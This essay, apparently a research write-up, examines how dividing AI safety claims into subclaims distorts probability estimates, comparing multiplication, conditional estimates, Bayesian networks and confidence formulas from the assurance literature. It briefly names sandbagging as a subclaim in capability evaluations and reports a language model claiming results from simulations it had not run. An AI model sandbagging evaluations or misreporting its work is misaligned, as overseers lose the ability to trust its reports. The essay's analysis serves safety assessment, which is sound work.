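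The theorem about doubts has a refined version for arguments that don't need all their premises. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an argument has four premises, with doubts of 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11. The conclusion requires the first premise and at least one of the next two, while the fourth is irrelevant. Adding all four doubts puts an upper limit of 9/11 on the doubt about the conclusion. The refined version ignores the fourth premise and gives half weight to the second and third, which lowers the limit to 3/11.

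A split can also omit a subclaim that the parent claim needs. If the subclaims are necessary for the parent claim but not sufficient, their joint probability is an upper bound on the parent claim's probability, and using it as the estimate makes the model look safer than it is. A side-claim about completeness is meant to show that nothing is missing. If some subclaims are unnecessary and others are missing, the joint probability is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

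### Safety claims and routes to harm

If multiplying the subclaims' probabilities gives too low an estimate, the error is cautious when the claim is that a model is safe, because it makes a board more reluctant to release the model. But when the subclaims are the steps of a route to harm, which must all occur for a harm to happen in one particular way, the low estimate makes the model look less dangerous.

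*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates risk from four factors: the number of attackers, how often they attack, the probability that the steps of an attack succeed, and the harm if they do. If an analyst multiplies these factors, halving the probability of success halves the estimated harm.

If a route to harm has a true probability of 10% and the assessor's bias has a constant of 0.8, a direct estimate would be 15%. Splitting the route into three equally likely steps gives 10%, and splitting it into ten gives 5%, so splitting first removes an overestimate and then produces an underestimate. The three-step estimate is accurate because each step has a true probability of about 46%, close to the 50% at which this bias disappears. Splitting a 90% safety claim has no such benefit because every added step moves the individual probabilities closer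 to 100%.

For a safety claim, the lower bound from sufficient parts gives a board a minimum for its confidence in safety. The probability of one route to harm likewise gives a minimum for the total risk, but this is not reassuring, because harm may come about in another way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) acknowledges that finer steps are easier for experts to estimate but commit modellers to particular pathways, so that they miss others that an expert's overall judgement might have covered. It also warns that experts who estimate narrow steps may each have a different mechanism in mind. The method therefore splits steps only until an expert can estimate each one and the model includes every way in which AI affects them.

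The product rule also understates the risk when the steps of an attack are positively dependent. An attacker skilled enough to break into a network is probably also better than average at avoiding detection. The same problem affects backup safeguards, which must all fail for harm to occur. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* warns that people who assume independence overestimate backups that share a model.

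*Use of stochastic orders and statistical dependence in error analysis* (2025) states the general rule for two components. If assuming independence underestimates the reliability of a system that needs both components, it overestimates the reliability of a system that needs only one. This follows from P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), where an error in P(A and B) produces an equal and opposite error in P(A or B).

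An analyst can also overstate a risk by listing many alternative routes to the same harm and slightly overestimating the probability of each. The LessWrong post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* proposes that this is "a kind of reverse multiple-stage fallacy". It adds that people rarely calculate the total probability explicitly, and more often just call the case for an outcome "disjunctive", meaning that any of several things would bring it about, and leave the listener to overestimate the total.

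If someone's estimates follow Costello and Watts's formula with d at 5%, ten mutually exclusive routes with a true total of 10% would get 14% when judged as a whole, but 59% when judged separately and added up. A person who never gives any route less than 5% would put the chance of at least one of ten independent routes at 40% or more, however far-fetched the routes were.

A commenter on the post observed that a disjunctive argument is logically a conjunctive argument about the negations, since "at least one route works" is false exactly when every route fails. Another commenter doubted that the two kinds of argument mirror each other fully, because people usually assume independence when they multiply probabilities and mutual exclusivity when they add them. An analyst can avoid both assumptions by estimating the chance that each route fails given that the earlier ones have failed, multiplying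 these chances, and subtracting the product from one.

Listing routes to harm is therefore the same operation as splitting a safety claim, and it is subject to the same bias. Suppose again that the true risk is 10% and the constant is 0.8. An assessor who divides the harm into ten steps that must all happen will estimate the risk at 5%, while one who divides it into ten equally likely routes, any of which would be enough, will estimate it at 23%. With a constant of 1.25, the steps give the higher estimate, 18% compared with 3% for the routes. Many risk models include several routes with several steps each, so the biases partly offset each other. With a constant of 0.8, ten routes of ten steps each would give an estimate of 7%.

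## Whether conditional estimates solve the problem

The chain rule gives a claim the same probability however finely an author divides it, but only if the assessor supplies correct conditional estimates.

Suppose a model has failed a developer's tests for four kinds of cyberattack. The developer makes four subclaims, one for each kind of attack, that the model cannot help with it. The parent claim is that the model cannot help with any of them. The same team ran all the tests. There is an 85% chance that the team drew out the model's full ability, in which case each subclaim is 98% likely to be true. If it did not, each is only 40% likely to be true, because a low score on a poor test is weak evidence. The subclaims are otherwise independent.

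The marginal probability of each subclaim is 0.85 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.40, or 89.3%. The probability that all four are true is 0.85 × 0.98⁴ + 0.15 × 0.40⁴, or 79%, but the product rule gives 0.893⁴, or 64%. If the developer merges the subclaims into two pairs, a good assessor will give each pair 84%, and the product rule gives 71%. If the developer merges all four into one claim, the assessor will give it the correct 79%. The answer depends on the number of parts even though the assessor judges every part correctly.

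The correct conditional estimates are 89.3%, 94.1%, 96.3% and 97.3%, and they multiply to 79%. They increase because each true subclaim is evidence that the testing was good. The chance that the testers drew out the full ability rises from 85% to 93% after one true subclaim, 97% after two and 99% after three. Bloomfield and Rushby give a smaller example, in which three subclaims at 90%, 85% and 80% multiply to 61%. Using conditional estimates of 89% and 95% for the second and third raises the product to 76%.

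Now take an assessor who knows the chain rule but moves only halfway from each marginal estimate to the correct conditional one.

| Method | Four subclaims | Two pairs | One merged claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule | 64% | 71% | 79% |
| Moving halfway | 71% | 75% | 79% |
| Correct conditional estimates | 79% | 79% | 79% |

Moving halfway removes only about half the error, and the result still depends on how finely the claim is split. With ten subclaims of this kind, the correct answer would be 69%, but the assessor who moves halfway would get 48%.

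### Imagined surprises and rival models

Yudkowsky had warned that people change their estimates too little when they only imagine a surprising event. A writer on LessWrong later argued, with 75% confidence, that this is the main reason multiplied conditional estimates come out too low. On this view, a forecaster's estimates for different stages often depend on the same general beliefs, such as a belief that incentives are powerful. When asked to suppose that an unlikely stage has happened, the forecaster accepts that event but doesn't revise the general belief that made it seem unlikely.

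The writer also argues that people often estimate these probabilities because someone else has reached a different answer. If several stages in a row turn out as that person predicted, the forecaster should trust that person's model more, even without understanding it. For example, a trader who has lost money betting against the market on three companies in three days will hesitate to do so on a fourth.

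For example, suppose a forecaster's own model gives each of six stages a 50% probability, but the forecaster sees a 20% chance that a rival model, which gives each stage 90%, is right instead. The marginal estimate for the last stage should be 58%. It should rise to 83% if the forecaster assumes the first five stages have happened, because that outcome is much more likely under the rival model. The probability of all six stages is 12%, compared with 1.6% on the forecaster's own model alone.

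As evidence, the writer looked at the probabilities that reviewers of Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI had given for each of its six steps. Of the 15 correlations between pairs of steps, 13 were positive. If each correlation were an independent coin toss, at least 13 would be positive only 0.4% of the time. The writer told readers to put almost no trust in this figure, because the correlations are not independent and the writer might not have reported a less convenient result.

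Reviewers who gave one step a high probability tended to give the others high probabilities too. This correlation could occur even if every reviewer had conditioned perfectly. It matters to someone who is unsure which reviewer to trust, because that person faces a choice between rival models like the one above.

The writer also offered a mathematical argument based on *Logical Induction* (2016). *Logical Induction* describes an idealised reasoner, called a logical inductor, that sets prices on mathematical sentences every day. No efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss. Suppose a fast program produces an endless list of sentences consistent with the reasoner's axioms. The writer claims that the reasoner's probability for the next sentence, given that all the earlier ones are true, approaches 1.

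The claim appears to follow from two theorems in *Logical Induction*, but both hold only in the limit. The first is that conditioning a logical inductor on new sentences yields another logical inductor that treats them as axioms. The second is that a logical inductor's probabilities approach 1 on any sequence of provable sentences that a fast program can list. A third theorem in the paper is that a logical inductor remains one even if someone changes its beliefs arbitrarily on finitely many days. The argument therefore puts no constraint on the conditional estimates for six stages, or for a thousand.

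Arithmetic leads to the same conclusion. If a reasoner gives a hundred claims a 10% chance of all being true, their conditional estimates must average about 98%. For four claims, an average of 56% is enough. In a short argument, the correct conditional estimates depend on how its subclaims are connected.

### How people judge what they only suppose

Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, tested whether supposing something changes people's estimates as much as learning it. In their third experiment, Princeton students estimated the chance that Bill Clinton had won, or lost, a swing state in the 1992 presidential election. One group first saw the real result from another state, a second group only supposed that result, and a control group received no result. The average estimate was 51% in the control group, 53% among those who supposed the result and 64% among those who learned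 it. Those who learned the result were more accurate, while those who supposed it did about as well as someone who answers 50% every time.

People changed their estimates less than a sixth as much when they supposed something was true as when they learned it was. An assessor who made that fraction of the correct adjustment in the four-subclaim example would get 66%, barely better than the product rule's 64%.

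That is probably too pessimistic. Each group had only twenty people, and the learners saw real results from several states during the session, so by the end they may have had more information than the supposers were asked to assume. In two earlier experiments with cards drawn from decks, Zhao and colleagues again found that supposers were less accurate than learners. But the supposers gave more extreme estimates than the learners in one experiment and less extreme estimates in the other, so supposing did not always make people too cautious.

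A larger experiment gives a milder result. In *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024) showed 450 people two bags with known numbers of blue and orange balls. A computer chose a bag at random and drew a ball from it. When people estimated how likely the ball was to have come from each bag, they were wrong by an average of 7 percentage points if they had seen its colour and 11 points if they had to imagine it. On a scale where 1 is the correct response to the evidence and lower values mean too little change, people scored 0.76 for a ball they saw and 0.63 for one they imagined.

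If an assessor responded at a strength of 0.63 to each supposed subclaim in the four-subclaim example, the answer would be 76%, only 3 points too low. The two experiments may differ so much because the people judging the balls knew exactly what was in each bag, like an assessor who has already written down the 98% and the 40%. The students judging Clinton's chances had to work out for themselves how closely the states' results were tied together. Judging how strongly subclaims depend on one another may be harder than updating once that strength is known.

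Aina and colleagues also had a third group consider both colours side by side before learning which one the computer had drawn. This removed the extra error when the two colours were equally informative, but had no effect when one was more informative than the other. Safety evidence is often lopsided in this way. In the four-subclaim example, one true subclaim multiplies the odds that the testing was good by about 2.5, while one false subclaim divides them by 30. So asking an assessor to imagine both cases may not help much.

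People do not seem to calculate conditional probabilities from their other beliefs, either. Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009), in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, found that direct estimates of P(A | B) did not closely match the ratio of P(A and B) to P(B), which they must equal for the terms in the chain rule to cancel. Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, describe earlier research as suggesting that people underweight both their prior beliefs and new evidence, though this varies widely between people and situations. Underweighting evidence leaves a conditional estimate too close to the marginal one, while underweighting prior beliefs can push it too far away.

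### Language models as assessors

A developer could ask a language model for the conditional estimates instead. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models on problems much like the four-subclaim example. For example, a model might read a news source's track record and then estimate, in separate conversations, how likely a claim was, how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely the claim would be if the source was careful and if it was not. The estimates about the source's carefulness and the conditional estimates can be combined into a probability for the claim, which should match the direct estimate.

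For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and combined answers differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Weaker models had the most trouble when a claim had several subclaims and the evidence was stated in words such as "usually". Most safety cases fit this description fairly well. On problems of this kind, the average gap for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 was equivalent to 15 to 20 percentage points for a probability near 50%. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its combined ones, while Gemini's tended to be lower, so the same correction would not work for both.

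Even the consistent models gave direct answers that were further from the true probabilities than from their own combined answers. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the distance to the true probabilities was about four times as large, measured in log-odds.

A model's estimates also depend on whether the assessor asks for them in one conversation or in separate ones. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for sets of related forecasts. When each question went to a separate conversation, the answers broke a rule of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions were in the same conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in thirty for Gemma 4. A developer should probably ask about all the subclaims in one conversation, although a model that can see its earlier answers may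 just be adjusting the later ones to fit them.

Filbry and colleagues also gave models every probability they needed to update on a series of experiments. The models did badly when they had to answer at once, but the best were nearly exact when they could reason first. For problems with no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had not run. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right answer. Updating on stated probabilities is thus largely a solved problem for good models with the right tools, but the writer of a safety case still has to find those probabilities.

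More detailed arguments may be harder for models to judge consistently. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models to forecast stock returns and measured inconsistency as the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. The forecasts became less consistent as the logical relationships between events became more complex, and irrelevant details could increase the inconsistency tenfold.

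Studies of other models show no general tendency to update too little. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models updated more consistently. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B updated by the right amount early in a long series of games but too little later. A model in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) changed its confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have after advice that contradicted it, but by nearly the right amount after advice that agreed with it. The result for agreeing advice is more relevant here because earlier subclaims in a safety argument usually support the later ones.

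### Writing the shared cause down

To describe fully how n yes-or-no claims depend on one another, an assessor needs a probability for every combination of true and false. There are 2ⁿ combinations and their probabilities add up to one, so the assessor has to estimate 2ⁿ − 1 of them. That means 15 estimates for four claims, 1,023 for ten, and more than two billion for Kaufman's 31 ways for cryonics to fail.

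The chain rule needs only n probabilities for n claims, because it uses only the case where every earlier claim is true. But estimating the last probability well means considering all the earlier claims at once. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post called doing this for about 30 events "a pretty daunting task".

A Bayesian network reduces the work. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to their direct effects, and the assessor estimates the probability of each item given only its direct causes. In the four-subclaim example, an arrow runs from the quality of the testing to each subclaim, so the assessor needs nine numbers: the 85% and two probabilities for each subclaim. Ten subclaims would require 21 numbers instead of 1,023. The assessor also no longer has to imagine that three subclaims are true and work out what that implies about the testers, because this can be calculated from the network.

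The network needs fewer estimates because it assumes that the subclaims are independent once we know whether the testing was good. If the same careless grader marked two of the four tests, that assumption is false and the network needs another cause. The network still relies on independence, but in a more plausible form than the product rule does. It also works only if the assessor includes the shared cause. Someone who takes good testing for granted will give each subclaim 98% and reach 92%, which is too high by more than the estimate from moving halfway is too low.

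Bloomfield and Rushby recommend Bayesian networks for groups of subclaims with complicated dependencies. In their software testing example, engineers derive both the software and the test oracle, the means of deciding whether the software passes a test, from the same specification. A mistake in the specification can make both wrong, so faulty software may pass. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that nobody can derive such a network automatically from a safety argument, and admit that their probabilities were "plucked from the air".

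Bloomfield and Rushby's example also shows how a mistake can go unnoticed in a network. In their table, incorrect software has a 5% chance of passing if the oracle is correct and a 30% chance if the oracle is bad, so its overall chance of passing cannot exceed 30%. They report 33%, but the probabilities they list give about 14%.

### What consistency checks can detect

An assessor can check conditional estimates by taking the subclaims in a different order, since the chain rule must give the same joint probability in any order. If starting with the third kind of attack gives 70% and starting with the first gives 79%, at least one estimate is wrong. The assessor can also estimate how likely the second subclaim would be if the first were false. In the four-subclaim example, the second subclaim has a probability of 94.1% if the first is true and 49% if it is false. The average of these two figures,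 weighted by the chances that the first subclaim is true or false, should equal the second subclaim's marginal probability, 89.3%.

Neither check would catch the assessor who always moves halfway. For any two subclaims, moving halfway gives a result midway between the product rule's answer and the correct one, whichever subclaim comes first. In the four-subclaim example, it gives 71% in every order. If the assessor also moves only halfway when imagining that the first subclaim is false, the estimate for the second will be 69% instead of 49%, and the weighted average will still be 89.3%. A coherent person who thought the two subclaims were less closely connected would give the same numbers, so these checks can detect estimates that contradict one another but can't detect that someone has misjudged the strength of a connection.

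Comparing the product with a direct estimate of the whole claim could reveal such an error. If the assessor gives 79% directly and 71% by combining the steps, at least one figure is wrong, but the difference does not show which to trust. Potash found that which figure was more accurate varied between models. Where the two were far apart, the combined figure was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the combined figure had the larger average error.

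A large gap is still a useful warning. In Potash's tests, every model's direct answers were roughly two to five times further from the truth on the problems where it was inconsistent than on the others. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, found something similar with older models such as GPT-4o. They checked whether P(A) × P(B | A) equalled the model's estimate for A and B together, and ran a similar check on three events. Forecasters that did better on some of these checks were also more accurate, with a correlation above 0.9.

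However, forcing the numbers to agree did not make forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers until they passed certain consistency checks, and it improved on those checks but not on others. An assessor who finds a gap between 71% and 79% should therefore go back to the evidence about the testing, since averaging the two figures would only hide the disagreement.

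### Errors that remain after conditioning

Correct conditioning does not correct an assessor's reluctance to give high probabilities, and it can increase the error that reluctance causes. In the four-subclaim example, the marginal estimates are all 89%, but the correct conditional estimates rise to 97%. An assessor who understands the dependence perfectly but never goes above 90% will get 65%, almost the same as the product rule's answer.

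Conditioning does not account for missing routes either. If a model that can help with one of these attacks might be harmless anyway, 79% is still too low an estimate of the chance that the model gives attackers no serious help. The LessWrong writer thought that missing routes matter less than people suppose, because in most such arguments the outcome is unlikely unless the listed stages happen. That is more plausible for a chain of events leading to a disaster than for a safety argument, where a model can be harmless for reasons that the developer never tested.

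Omitting a subclaim has the opposite effect, and the size of the effect depends on whether that subclaim shares a cause with the others. If the developer forgot a fifth kind of attack that the same team would have tested in the same way, including it would lower the answer only from 79% to 77%, because four true subclaims already make it very likely that the testing was good. But suppose the developer forgot to ask whether users could make the model more capable after its release, and the chance that they could not is 80% however good the tests were. Including that subclaim would lower the answer from 79% to 63%.

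## Confidence formulas tested by dividing the same system differently

Besides multiplication, safety engineers have proposed combining confidence in subclaims using averages, networks, and rules that score belief and uncertainty separately. If the system and the evidence stay the same, any of these formulas should give roughly the same overall confidence however the subclaims are divided.

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques from fifteen papers, looking for cases where the formulas give implausible answers. Five techniques used Bayesian networks, one used weighted averages, and six used Dempster–Shafer theory or something close to it. Those six separately score the evidence for a claim, the evidence against it and the remaining uncertainty.

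For each technique, they tried to reproduce the proposers' own worked example, then altered it to look for an implausible result. They kept the original weights and rules where they could, so that the result could not be blamed on odd inputs. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques. Two of the other papers had no worked example, and the third had one that was hard to vary plausibly.

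Graydon and Holloway list three techniques as sensitive to how an analyst divides hazards. A hazard is a dangerous state of the system, and an analyst can define it broadly or split it into several narrower ones.

### Nineteen hazards relabelled as one

Their main case uses a technique by Ayoub and colleagues. An engineer scores each piece of evidence for sufficiency, insufficiency and uncertainty, and the three scores add up to one. The technique scores the claim that all hazards are under control by taking a weighted average of the hazards' scores. Ayoub and colleagues give every hazard the same weight in their example.

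Graydon and Holloway imagine a system with 21 hazards. Hazards 1 to 19 each have a formal proof with a sufficiency of 0.8. The proof for hazard 20 is worthless, because someone entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover, so its sufficiency is 0.05. Hazard 21 has other evidence, with a sufficiency of 0.815. The average is

(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765

They then relabel hazards 1 to 19 as a single hazard with a sufficiency of 0.8. The system's dangerous states, protections and evidence do not change. They report that its sufficiency falls from 0.765 to 0.079, making an acceptable argument unacceptable.

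The figure of 0.079 looks like a mistake. Equal weights for what are now three hazards give (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 3 = 0.555, while dividing the same sum by 21 gives 0.079. Equal weights therefore explain a fall to 0.555 but not the rest of the reported drop.

The change of verdict is also doubtful. Ayoub and colleagues did not state an exact test, but they rejected one argument because its uncertainty was very high relative to its sufficiency. With the correct division, merging the hazards lowers the uncertainty from 0.096 to 0.075, so the argument would probably still pass.

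Even so, a change of labels should not move the score by 21 points. The nineteen well-supported hazards had 19/21 of the total weight before the merger and have only a third after it. If the merged hazard kept all nineteen shares, the average would stay at 0.765. Graydon and Holloway accept that equal weights may be the cause, but they point out that the papers' only guidance on choosing weights is their examples, and every example that gives weights for hazards uses equal ones.

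Both averages also hide the worthless proof for hazard 20. Confidence that every hazard is under control can hardly exceed confidence that hazard 20 is under control, which is close to zero. Graydon and Holloway found that six of the twelve techniques let good evidence mask missing or contrary evidence in this way. Dividing the well-supported hazards more finely makes the masking worse.

### Averaging and multiplying err in opposite directions

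The second technique, by Yamamoto, averages ratings that run from −2 (strongly unsatisfied) to 2 (strongly satisfied). In Graydon and Holloway's example, where the arithmetic is right this time, nine hazards are rated 2. The tenth is rated −1 because the only evidence is the responsible engineer's opinion that it probably isn't under control. The system's overall rating is 1.85, which rounds to "strongly satisfied". Merging the first nine hazards into one lowers the overall rating to 1.25, which rounds to "satisfied".

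The third technique, by Cyra and Górski, multiplies beliefs when every subclaim is necessary. Graydon and Holloway gave it a system with twenty hazards. They were certain that four were under control, and had very high confidence about thirteen and high confidence about three. The technique returned very low confidence that the system was safe. When they had only high confidence about fifteen of the hazards, it returned no confidence.

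They did not relabel any hazards in this case, so it does not directly test splitting. It does show small doubts adding up, and they warn that the effect will worsen with more hazards. They call the result implausible, but a low score may be correct if the doubts are separate. Their more convincing complaint is that the technique gave similar scores to a system with ordinary doubts about many hazards and to one with evidence that a hazard was not under control.

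### The reply that real divisions are not arbitrary

Bloomfield and Rushby answered this critique in the December 2025 report that set out their new method. One of their new rules is a weighted average, so the objection about hazards applies to it. They illustrate the objection with two subclaims at 95% and 50% confidence, which average 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten smaller subclaims, each also at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%.

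Bloomfield and Rushby consider the example contrived. They say an author should use this rule only where an argument divides naturally, which leaves little room for arbitrary choices. Where some choice remains, they expect confidence in the subclaims to adjust to the division. For example, someone who divides a test campaign into ten parts will have less confidence in each part than in the whole.

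The average would stay at 72.5% only if confidence in each of the ten parts dropped to about 75%. Whether confidence would drop that far depends on what the parts are.

| What the ten parts are | Confidence in each | New average |
|---|---|---|
| Parts that keep the original figure | 95% | 91% |
| Narrower claims, independent and together 95% likely | 99.5% | 95% |
| Equal shares of the test evidence for one claim | 57% | 57% |

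The last row assumes that the assessor was 50% confident before any testing and that each share of the evidence multiplies the odds by the same amount. Bloomfield and Rushby are right that a smaller campaign earns less confidence, but under these assumptions the average falls by 16 points from 72.5%. It would stay the same only if the assessor had started at about 71%.

For hazards, confidence rises instead. The claim that one hazard is under control is at least as likely to be true as the claim that it and nine others all are. Letting the assessor adjust the figures therefore raises the average further, from 91% to 95%.

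Splitting a subclaim can change the overall confidence when every subclaim gets equal weight. Bloomfield and Rushby's own formula can avoid this, because it weights each subclaim by its share of the total risk. If the original subclaim had half the weight, its ten parts should have a twentieth each, and the result stays at 72.5% as long as their confidences average 95%.

One software example averages confidence in three subclaims to get 96%: that the specification is correct (99%), that the software passed its tests (97%), and that the means of judging the tests is correct (92%). Splitting the first subclaim into ten, each at 99%, would raise the average to 98%. The three subclaims also don't cover separate risks, because a bad way of judging tests undermines the test results.

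Bloomfield and Rushby have a stronger reply to the examples in which good evidence masks bad. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they favour safety cases whose subclaims logically guarantee the parent claim, and they require reviewers to judge every subclaim true before anyone calculates confidence. A worthless proof would therefore halt the assessment before it could be averaged with better evidence.

This screening does not help when all the subclaims pass. Two subclaims at 99% and 90% average 94.5%. Splitting the first into ten subclaims, each at 99%, raises the average to 98.2%, which cuts the remaining doubt by two-thirds without any new evidence.

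### Four rules for four kinds of argument

Bloomfield and Rushby ask an assessor to imagine every scenario in which the parent claim would be false. Each subclaim rules out some of these scenarios, and the right rule for combining confidence in the subclaims depends on how the scenarios they rule out overlap.

When two lines of evidence support the same claim in unrelated ways, the combined doubt is calculated by multiplying their separate doubts. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%. The doubts are 5% and 10%, so the combined doubt is 0.5% and the confidence is 99.5%.

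When subclaims cover separate parts of the risk, the overall confidence is the average of the confidences in each subclaim, weighted by its share of the risk. In the paper's example, one hazard accounts for 60% of the risk, a second for 30% and everything else for 10%. Confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% in the respective subclaims give an overall confidence of 90.5%.

If one line of evidence covers everything that another does, the second adds nothing, so the paper uses the highest confidence given by any single line. According to the paper, such arguments have little practical use, but the maximum gives a cautious figure when nobody can show that two lines of evidence are independent.

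They use the chain rule when each subclaim builds on the ones before it, as they did when recalculating Barrett, Fox and colleagues' cyber example.

Each rule responds differently when an author splits a subclaim into narrower claims that are together equivalent to it. Suppose the assessor's probabilities are coherent and the original subclaim has a doubt of 10%. Each part then has a doubt of at most 10%, because the original is true only if every part is true. Multiplying the doubts of two parts gives at most 1%, so splitting raises the resulting confidence unless the doubt was already zero. Taking the maximum confidence gives a result that is the same or higher. The chain rule leaves confidence unchanged. An equal-weight average moves towards the confidence of whichever subclaim the author has divided most finely.

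Bloomfield and Rushby compare their rules and the two older ones on three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%. The first two columns below come from their comparison, and the third follows from the reasoning above.

| Rule | Result | Effect of splitting a subclaim into narrower claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 55% | Falls or stays the same |
| Product rule | 61% | Falls if the parts are positively dependent |
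| Chain rule | 76% | Stays the same |
| Equal-weight average | 85% | Moves towards the parts' confidence |
| Weighted average | 86.5% | Stays the same if the parts share the old weight and average the old confidence |
| Maximum | 90% | Rises or stays the same |
| Product of doubts | 99.7% | Rises |

The weighted average uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the chain rule uses the conditional estimates of 89% and 95% given earlier.

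A developer who wants a high confidence score gains by merging subclaims under the older rules, but by splitting them under the product-of-doubts rule. The choice of rule can also matter more than how finely the claim is divided, since the same three numbers can give a doubt of 45% or 0.3%.

Splitting evidence is different from splitting a claim into narrower claims. If ten equal shares of a test campaign support the same claim, multiplying their doubts gives the original 5% when each share's doubt is about 74%. Bloomfield and Rushby's point about smaller campaigns holds exactly for this rule, although they made it to defend averaging.

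The author's choices about the side-claim also affect the calculated confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the combined confidence in the subclaims by confidence in the side-claim. This avoids one of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, in which confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, yet confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%. With multiplication, confidence in safety would fall to about 0.1%.

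But a side-claim works logically like any other subclaim, so an author could state it as one. Suppose an argument has two subclaims at 90% and a completeness condition at 50%. Treating the condition as a side-claim to an averaged argument lowers the overall confidence from 90% to 45%, while treating it as a third subclaim with equal weight lowers it only to 77%.

### When confidence can exceed the weakest subclaim

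If all three subclaims in the table must be true for the parent claim to be true, no coherent assessor can be more than 80% confident in the parent. Four of the seven rules give more than that.

Bloomfield and Rushby do not consider this an error. In their method, reviewers checking the logic require every subclaim to be true, but assessors measuring confidence add up the scenarios that at least one subclaim has eliminated. They acknowledge that this departs from the standard reading of probabilistic logic.

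The departure is legitimate when the percentages measure how strongly separate lines of evidence support the same claim. In the unreachable-code example, the 95% and the 90% both express confidence that the program contains no such code. If the tests are worthless, the analysis still supports the claim, so the two together can justify more confidence than either alone.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "fusion", which combines several sources that bear on one claim, from logical combination, which combines claims about different things. It also uses different forms of fusion for independent and dependent sources. An author who has to label each step this way is less likely to apply a formula meant for combining evidence to a list of requirements.

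Multiplying doubts can overstate confidence even when several sources bear on the same claim. Suppose an assessor was already 80% confident that the program had no unreachable code before seeing the tests or the analysis. The 95% and 90% both include that starting confidence, so combining them counts it twice. If the two results are independent once we know whether the claim is true, Bayes' theorem gives 97.7%. The remaining doubt is 2.3%, more than four times the 0.5% that multiplying the doubts gives.

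A weighted average is valid when exactly one of several situations will arise and the parent claim concerns only that one. Suppose a system has a 60% chance of meeting one set of conditions, a 30% chance of meeting a second and a 10% chance of meeting a third. The weighted average of 90.5% is then the probability that the system copes with whichever conditions it meets. The probability that it could cope with all three is at most 80%.

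A weighted average over types of cyberattack could therefore estimate the chance that an AI model fails to help with one randomly chosen attack. The usual claim in an inability argument is that the model cannot help with any of these attacks, and the average could not show how likely that is.

The parent claim requires all four subclaims, on coverage, elicitation, sandbagging and low scores, so if one fails, the others don't make up for it. With 90% confidence in each, multiplying the four 10% doubts together would give 99.99% confidence in the parent claim. But that confidence can exceed 90% only if there are reasons to think the model is harmless even if a subclaim fails, and the number of subclaims is not such a reason.

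### Low products as warning signals

Bloomfield and Rushby give two reasons for no longer recommending the product rule and the sum of doubts for general use. Both methods produce values that fall at each level of an argument, so confidence in the top claim always comes out very low. Both also take little account of the argument's structure, treating two independent proofs of one fact the same way as two separate requirements.

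The second reason is better. A low result can be correct, and Barrett, Fox and colleagues had warned that doubts too small to matter individually can become significant in a large argument. With a hundred subclaims at 99% confidence, multiplying the confidences gives 37%, while adding up the doubts and subtracting them from 100% gives zero. The 37% is correct if all hundred subclaims are necessary and their doubts are unrelated, but it is much too low if the same mistake would make many of them false together.

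Bloomfield and Rushby keep both rules as supplements because the rules are highly sensitive to a weak subclaim and to the number of subclaims. If one of twenty subclaims at 99% is lowered to 80%, the average falls only from 99% to 98%, but the product falls from 82% to 66%. A reviewer who looked only at the average could easily miss the weak subclaim.

The warning is most useful when the reviewer looks for its cause. If the cause is one weak subclaim, the developer needs better evidence for it. If the cause is many small doubts, the reviewer should ask whether they have a common source and whether every subclaim is necessary.

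### What counterexamples can show

One counterexample refutes the claim that a formula can be trusted in every case. When two descriptions of the same system and evidence get very different scores, at least one score is wrong. The scores alone do not show which, and for the relabelled hazards both were far too high.

Counterexamples also cannot show how often a formula fails in practice. Graydon and Holloway acknowledge that an imperfect technique might do better on average than the alternatives, but they think its proposers would need experiments or historical studies to prove it. They add that their results do not show that the underlying theories of probability are mistaken.

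Bloomfield and Rushby repeated in a March 2026 revision that their method is not susceptible to these counterexamples. The screening for soundness supports this claim in cases where good evidence hides bad, but the equal-weight average still changes with how the system is divided. Avoiding known counterexamples would not prove the method accurate.

The techniques that Graydon and Holloway reviewed had little empirical support. Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge short arguments, and found that the formulas' results differed from the students' answers by about as much as the students' answers differed when they repeated the task. But the researchers had used the same answers to set the formulas' parameters, and agreement between the formulas and the students does not show that either is right. Another group surveyed 21 safety experts, and 13 agreed that its technique would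 make assessments more accurate, but the survey recorded only their opinions.

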